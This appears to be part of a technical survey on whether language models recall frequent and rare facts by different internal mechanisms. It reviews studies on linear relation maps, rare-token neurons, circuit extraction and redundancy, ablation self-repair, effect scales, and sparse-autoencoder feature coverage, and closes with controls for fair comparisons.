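The causality score correlated strongly with how often a relation's subjects and answers occur together. The correlation across relations was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the answers alone. The score was consistently high, averaging above 0.9, once the average number of co-occurrences in a relation exceeded a threshold.

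| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The thresholds seem to depend on exposure, not on the stage of training. In the OLMo models, relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens were very likely to have a good linear map by then. The smaller OLMo model needed more exposure, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

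The study compares frequent relations with rare ones, so it compares frequent and rare facts only indirectly. Its figures are averages for whole relations, and they don't mean that the mechanism for a single fact changes once that fact has appeared a thousand times. A rare fact in a frequent relation could use the same map as the better-known facts in that relation.

For frequent relations, the result is evidence against dedicated components. A map fitted to eight subjects works for nearly all the others, which would be surprising if each subject's answer had to pass through components that serve only that subject. But the map summarises the whole path from the subject to the output, so it can't show which components are involved.

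A second mechanism is more plausible for rare relations. The names of stars and their constellations occur together only about 21 times on average. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still gave the right constellation for 84% of the stars, but the causality score was only 44%. The model therefore gets many of these facts right without a single linear map for the relation. The gap was similar for companies and their products. In the other 22 relations, accuracy didn't exceed causality by nearly as much.

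This result comes closer than any other in these comparisons to showing a separate process for rare facts, but there are simpler explanations. Some star names contain the name of the constellation, as in Alpha Centauri, so the model may not have to recall those facts. The components that recall frequent facts could also handle weakly represented subjects in a way that a linear map doesn't capture. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the models recall these facts.

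They also tried to predict frequency from the quality of the linear map and the model's confidence. With OLMo-7B, about 70% of the predictions for how often an answer appears in the training text were within a factor of ten of the true count. Predictions for how often the subject and answer occur together were barely better than always guessing the average, which is hard to beat because these counts lie close together. Still, for single facts, these measurements are a better guide to how common the answer is than to how common the fact is.

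Single predictions can also be far off. When the researchers applied the method to GPT-J, the facts about the mothers of Prince William and Prince Harry gave two estimates of how often Princess Diana appears, 5,826 and 131. The actual count was 27,094.

### Rare tokens

Other studies look for components that handle rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, sampled 25,088 tokens of ordinary web text. They excluded an erratic group of extremely rare tokens, then defined rare tokens as the 15% with the lowest frequency. One at a time, they replaced each neuron's activation in the last MLP layer with its average and measured how much the loss rose or fell.

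With common tokens, the influence of the neurons falls smoothly from the most to the least important. In a related paper, Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, describes the decline as

$$\log|\Delta \mathcal{L}| \approx -1.84\,\log(\text{rank}) + \beta,$$

so the tenth neuron has about one seventieth of the influence of the first. With rare tokens, a group at the top of the ranking is more influential than this rule predicts. Liu puts the group at 15 to 20 neurons, while Liu and colleagues put it at around 1% of the layer. It appears in both GPT-2 and Pythia models.

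Neurons will look more influential for rare tokens than for common ones even if they affect the logits of both equally, because models usually predict rare tokens with less confidence. Lowering the correct token's logit by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, but by about 0.1 if the probability was 0.01. This effect applies to all the neurons, so it doesn't explain why a few stand out.

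The extra neurons don't seem to form a separate module. Liu tested whether they fall into groups whose activations rise and fall together, using a score called modularity. In GPT-2 XL, the scores were 0.11 for neurons that promote the tokens and 0.07 for those that suppress them. Random sets of neurons scored 0.09. The extra neurons are still somewhat coordinated. Liu and colleagues found that the neurons' joint activity varies in fewer dimensions than that of random neurons.

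Rare tokens don't reach the extra neurons by a special path either. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens correlated at 0.89. In GPT-2 XL, removing the most important single head lowered these neurons' activation by 8.2%, hardly more than the 7.4% for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer lowered it by 45.3%. Liu describes the findings as correlational. The paper's definition of a rare token is unclear. The main text divides tokens at the median frequency, while the appendix requires fewer than 100 occurrences for rare tokens and more than 10,000 for common ones.

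This result concerns rare tokens, not rare facts, so it may not contradict the hypothesis, even though additional late components for what is rare seem to be the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. An obscure sculptor's birth in Paris is a rare fact with a very common answer, and "Reykjavik" is an uncommon word even though its being the capital of Iceland is a frequent fact. Many rare tokens in web text have nothing to do with facts, and the model can often copy a rare word from earlier in the same passage without recalling anything.

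An obscure name usually consists of several tokens that also appear in other names or words, so a rare subject may contain no rare tokens. The extra neurons are in the last MLP layer, which acts just before the prediction, so they probably respond to the rarity of the next word rather than the rarity of the subject.

The rare-token studies therefore favour none of the three accounts of factual recall. They give another reason to distinguish rare facts from rare answers, because a rare answer may involve extra neurons in late layers even when the model recalls rare and frequent facts in the same way.

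## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

A model may recall frequent and rare facts by the same mechanism even if the circuits extracted for them have few connections in common. The extraction itself can produce such a difference, and so can the way a researcher rescales, averages or labels the results.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this inference on a task in which only word frequency changes. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and the model has to continue with D. In the actual prompts, five words precede the one to copy, and ten unrelated words separate the sequence from its repetition.

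The words came from four frequency bands, based on counts in the Pythia models' public training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same spread of lengths, and each prompt used words from only one band. Prompts in a control condition used words from all four bands, with common words appearing more often. The team extracted 75 circuits, three for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

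The extraction algorithm, ACDC, starts with all the connections (edges) between heads and MLPs and tries to remove them one at a time. It replaces what an edge $e$ carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words from the same band take the place of the repeated ones. It then drops the edge if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus e}\right) < \tau .$$

The left side measures how far the prediction of $C$ without $e$ is from the full model's prediction. The team chose the threshold $\tau$ on the control condition and used the same value for every band, so separate tuning can't explain differences between bands.

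At first, the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than those for common words. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for the rarest band kept 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Transfer was also uneven in this model, where circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of the common-word prompts right, but circuits from the two more common bands got only 71.7% of the rare-word prompts right.

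The repeated extractions suggest that most of the difference between circuits from different bands also appears between circuits from the same band. The researchers measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits from the same band, extracted with different words, had an overlap of 0.385. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032. A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band would have seen two very different circuits and could not have known that a second run on the same band differs almost as much.

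### Testing circuits on the other bands

To find out what the differing edges do, the team started with the core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The transfer efficiency is the average rise on the other conditions divided by the rise on the band itself. It is 1 if the added edges help all bands equally and close to 0 if they help only their own band.

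In Pythia 1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in the 70-million-parameter model, which got only 30–67% of the prompts right to begin with. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

The added edges help so much because the strict core is incomplete. In Pythia 1.4B, it recovers only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Larger models probably have several interchangeable routes for the same computation, and small differences between prompts affect which ones the algorithm keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits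 differ in structure but there's no reliable sign that they compute different things.

In a second experiment, which didn't depend on the extracted circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. These figures are for the layer where copying worked best, which was one of the last few layers. By then the state may contain little more than the answer, so the result is weaker support than it seems.

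In the experiment with added edges, the circuits did have a small advantage on their own band, of 1.6–2.9 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers set removed activations to zero instead of using values from corrupted prompts, but this damaged the larger models so badly that little was left to measure. When they used average values instead, the advantage was not significant in any model, although transfer efficiency in Pythia 1.4B fell to 66%. The circuits may therefore still be weakly specialised.

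The researchers repeated the main analyses on a grammatical task: choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%. Circuits for rare words were no longer systematically larger, and the uneven transfer reversed direction in four of the five models. The larger rare-word circuits in the copying task are therefore not a general consequence of rarity.

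Predictions do seem to settle later for rare words than for common ones. In the copying task, they settled 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% of the way for common ones. This resembles Bajpai and colleagues' finding that the right answer emerges earlier for popular questions. But the copying task's circuits from different frequency bands are largely interchangeable, so late emergence alone is poor evidence that rare facts have their own late mechanism.

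### A task with two known mechanisms

To check that the method doesn't always report a single mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a task that requires two. The first token of each prompt determines which rule the model must follow. Under one rule, it must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the sequence and answer from a table of word pairs memorised in training.

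Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules, copying and recalling memorised pairs. In six of these, removing attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, while removing MLPs there damaged only recall. The team's usual procedure, applied to these six, found circuits with an overlap of 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules. Transfer efficiency was about −0.06, meaning that edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

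The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLPs. The hypothesis about facts requires a much smaller difference. For example, a frequent fact could use the same early route as a rare one and add a few late neurons of its own.

The study is also limited because neither copying nor agreement requires recalling a fact. In the copying task, the answer is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to retrieve a link between subject and answer. The circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLPs, so two bands could use different neurons or features inside the same MLP and still have identical circuits. The algorithm also keeps or drops each edge at all token positions at once, so a transfer test could overstate how much of their mechanism facts share if they use the same edge at different positions.

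For facts, the closest counterpart is the circuit exchange by Ou and colleagues, where success depended on the facts the circuit had to recall and hardly on those it was extracted from. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried a gradient-based extraction method of the kind used in that exchange. The edges it selected had an overlap of only 0.28–0.60 with those selected by ACDC, but circuits again had no consistent advantage on their own band.

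How researchers run a circuit matters too. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing edges, including those the algorithm didn't select. In the copying task, this raised the strict core's accuracy by 22–85 points. With so much of the model restored, nearly any circuit might seem to transfer, so a convincing exchange has to keep only the selected edges.

### Several routes to the same fact

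The early part of factual recall also has interchangeable routes. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly.

In their example, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the answer is "German". They first looked for the earliest layer after which the states at Merkel's name need no more processing. To find it, they copied one layer's output at those positions into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Layer 9 was the earliest that worked.

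They then tried to skip layers before that point. They fed the embedding of Merkel's name directly into a later layer, while the skipped layers held states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. In the example, they could jump to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and from layer 4 to layer 8, so layers 4 and 8 form one minimal path. A second search allowed the path to end anywhere in the model.

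| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the first path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most first paths used several layers, so no single layer retrieved the fact. The claim that retrieval is non-contiguous fits Qwen better than Llama, where about two thirds of the first paths skipped no layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of the first path to the end of the second still gave the right answer.

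Hochman and colleagues' result shows that comparing circuits for rare and frequent facts could easily mislead, though they didn't make that comparison themselves. Suppose a researcher finds that one fact needs layers 4 and 8 and another needs layers 6, 11 and 14. The model could be using two mechanisms, or both routes could be available for both facts. To tell which, the researcher would have to test whether the model can recall each fact through the other's route.

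It isn't clear whether models use the second routes in normal operation. Hochman and colleagues found them only by interfering with the model, and suggest they might be remnants of training. The depth of these routes also depends on the intervention. When the skipped layers received earlier states from Merkel's name instead of states about Gates, the second routes ended about three to four layers later on average, though the number of layers needed hardly changed.

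### Compensation after an ablation

Redundancy can also make the damage from removing a component smaller than the component's normal contribution to the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablate one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another layer can change its output to compensate.

The same work found that late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the most likely token. This can also hide part of an ablation's effect. Suppose a relay adds 6 to the right answer's logit and late MLPs subtract 2. Without the relay, the answer is no longer the most likely token, so the MLPs might stop subtracting. The logit would then fall by only 4, although the relay had contributed 6.

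Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text and found that models from several families and of different sizes compensated for the loss. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. In some cases, later components compensated by more than the head's original effect.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" identifies two reasons why the rest of a model partly compensates when an attention head is removed. The first is the rescaling of the residual stream just before the unembedding. If removing the head makes the stream shorter, the model scales up everything that remains. For instance, if the stream's length falls from 10 to 9, each remaining contribution grows by about 11%. The second is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of what the head writes.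 When the head is gone, they have less to cancel.

Compensation could hide a difference between frequent and rare facts, or create one. Suppose the relay for a frequent fact adds 6 logits, but removing it makes a backup head add 4, so the net loss is 2. The relay for a rare fact adds only 2 logits and has no backup, so removing it also causes a loss of 2. Judged by ablation alone, the two facts would seem to depend equally on their relays. Without the backup head, the losses would be 6 and 2.

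A small drop in the logit after removing one component isn't good evidence that a frequent fact has no relay, because other components may compensate. Rushing and Nanda didn't test whether this compensation depends on fact frequency. An experimenter can estimate compensation by comparing the component's direct contribution to the logit with the drop after its removal. Removing the suspected backup at the same time gives a stronger test.

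### Locating a fact and editing it

According to Hochman and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that researchers can edit facts at particular locations, but that the most effective locations often differ from those that tracing identifies. This counts against the idea that a fact is stored in one place, because that place should also be the best one to edit.

They suggest that an edit may work because it changes a step the model needs, even if the fact isn't stored there. If layers 4 and 8 both have to transform Merkel's representation, an edit at layer 8 could produce a new answer even when most of the relevant information comes from layer 4. They propose this based on the paths they found, but they didn't test it by editing facts.

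Redundancy doesn't fully explain why editing works, because a backup route should keep promoting the old answer. The edit probably has to outweigh that route, and the strong signals from Meng and colleagues' method could do that.

Finding that rare facts are easiest to edit in different layers from frequent facts would not show that the model stores them there. Those layers might only be where a new signal can most easily override the old one, and a weakly learned fact may be easy to override in almost any layer.

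### Effects on different scales

In causal tracing, a raw effect can look small for a rare fact just because the model is less confident about that fact. Dividing the raw effect by the total effect corrects for this, but the result still depends on the choice of scale.

Suppose that restoring a state raises the probability of a frequent answer from 0.1 to 0.5, and that its clean value is 0.9. For a rare answer with a clean value of 0.2, restoring the state raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.125. The raw effects differ by a factor of more than five, but restoring the state recovers half of the lost probability in both cases.

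The result changes again on a scale of log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where raising the answer's logit by 1 always has an effect of 1.

| | Raw effect | Share of lost probability recovered | Share of lost log-odds recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent fact | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| Rare fact | 0.075 | 50% | 64% |

On this scale, the state matters more for the rare fact. Log-odds are usually better for comparing contributions, because components add to logits, not probabilities. Researchers should choose a scale before looking at the results, since these three measures give different answers.

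Dividing by a small number magnifies measurement error. If damage lowers a rare answer's probability only from 0.06 to 0.05, an error of 0.002 changes the recovered share by 20 percentage points. For a similar reason, Bayat Makou and colleagues left their smallest model out of the 99% estimate, because its low accuracy made the figure unstable. Averaging the effects over many facts before dividing gives a more stable result, but facts with large effects then dominate it.

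### Averages over different facts

Averaging over facts can also make concentrated recall look diffuse. If ten rare facts each depend on a single, different component, each component's average share is 0.1 and the effective number of components is 10. If ten frequent facts all depend on the same component, its average share is 1 and the effective number is 1.

In this example, each rare fact has its own component, while the frequent facts share one. The averages suggest nearly the opposite, with a dedicated relay for frequent facts and assembly for rare ones. Calculating the effective number for each fact before averaging would give 1 for both groups. Separately measuring how much the facts' components overlap would then show which group has dedicated ones.

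Measuring one fact at a time makes noise a bigger problem. Suppose a single component carries the whole effect, and measurement error adds 0.01 to the apparent effect of each of 100 others. The effective number of components is then about 12 if the true effect is 0.4, but about 93 if it is 0.04. A rare fact with the smaller effect would look widely distributed only because its one real contribution is small compared with the noise, and converting the effects into shares doesn't correct this. Testing several wordings of each fact separately would help distinguish real contributions from errors that don't repeat.

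Averages can also make recall look more localised than it is, as in Saynova and colleagues' mixture of recalled facts and guesses.

Combining results from different models can be just as misleading. Across all five Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a circuit's relative size and the share of its edges common to all conditions. Within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01. The combined correlation arose because the smaller models had both larger circuits, relative to the number of available edges, and more edges in common. Any correlation between fact frequency and a circuit property should therefore be checked within each model too.

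### Rare concepts missing from the dictionary

Studies of features have an additional source of error, because a sparse dictionary may have no feature for a rare subject. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were active.

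The model could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To see which concepts were missing, they checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts usually had a feature, while rare ones often didn't.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a rough rule for the threshold. A dictionary with $N$ live features has about an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in every $N$ tokens. For the largest dictionary, that is once in about 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

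A missing feature doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept, because several general features can identify it together. In the researchers' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. The assembly account predicts such combinations for rare facts, but the dictionary could also produce them. The model may have a direction for an obscure sculptor that the dictionary can represent only as a mixture of "sculptor", "French" and "nineteenth century".

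The dictionaries commonly used in research on facts are much smaller. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries with 16,384 features per layer for the Gemma 2 models. If the rule held for these dictionaries, a concept would have to occur about once in every 16,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature, and very few people are mentioned that often. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from one layer of one model, but it suggests that a dictionary's lack of specific features for rare subjects is weak evidence about the model.

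It's also unclear whether the threshold depends on frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's, because the two texts were very similar. Training a new dictionary on text that mentions the rare subjects more often, without changing the model, could show which. If specific features then appeared, that would mean the earlier dictionary had missed them.

The dictionary's error, the part of the activation it fails to rebuild, also needs checking. The three dictionaries for Claude explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may have been missing. If the error is larger for rare subjects, it may contain whatever is specific to them. An experimenter can remove the error as well as the features and measure how much worse the answer gets.

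A feature's apparent role can change with the dictionary, even when the model stays the same. Cho and colleagues studied features tied to a single word in six models. They removed each feature and checked whether the word's rank, as read from the same layer, stayed within twice its original value. In Gemma 3 1B, it did for 91% of the features from one dictionary but only 68% of those from another, so single features look replaceable more often with the first. They found an even larger contrast with a third type of dictionary, but they used that type on different models, which may account for part of the difference.

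A feature can have a convincing label even if the model doesn't use it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points, yet which scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Researchers who find general features for rare facts should therefore repeat the analysis with a random dictionary and test whether removing the features changes the model's answer.

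### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison of frequent and rare facts should use the same relations in both groups. Hochman and colleagues found that models use different layers for different relations, and that some broad attributes, such as a place's continent, need fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters. The order of relations differed between the two models, so researchers can't correct for it with a general rule. If the frequent group has more questions about continents and the rare group has more about headquarters, the difference in circuits may have nothing to do with frequency.

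Compared names should have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a comparison of "Paris" with a five-token village name would mostly show the extra processing needed for the longer name. Hochman and colleagues matched the number of tokens whenever they swapped one subject for another, partly so that the positions in the two prompts lined up.

Confidence is harder to match, because frequency probably affects recall partly by making the model more confident. Researchers would have to pair the rare facts the model is most confident about with the frequent facts it is least confident about, and neither set would be typical. The comparison would still help distinguish the two explanations. At equal confidence, most of the difference between the groups should disappear if they share a mechanism that receives inputs of different strength. The difference should remain if only frequent facts have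 relays, unless the rare facts chosen have relays too. Researchers should select the facts with one set of wordings and measure effects with another. Otherwise, the rare group will include facts that scored unusually high by chance and will look weaker when measured again.

To separate the effect of a rare fact from that of a rare answer, the frequent-fact and rare-fact groups should each include both common and uncommon answers. A component that responds to how rare the answer word is should behave the same way for frequent and rare facts when their answers are equally common. The answers must also pass the test that uses invented names to detect guessing.

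Researchers then need to extract each circuit several times and test it on facts not used in the extraction. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Researchers should measure accuracy relative to the full model's accuracy on the same facts, because even a perfect circuit can't recall rare facts that the model gets wrong. The circuits should also have similar sizes, since larger ones may transfer better just because they include more of the model.

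A test for dedicated components has to check whether circuits transfer within the frequent group, as well as between the frequent and rare groups. If each frequent fact has its own relay, a circuit extracted from some frequent facts should also fail on others with the same relation. The test has to compare neurons or features at the final position, where a late relay would act.
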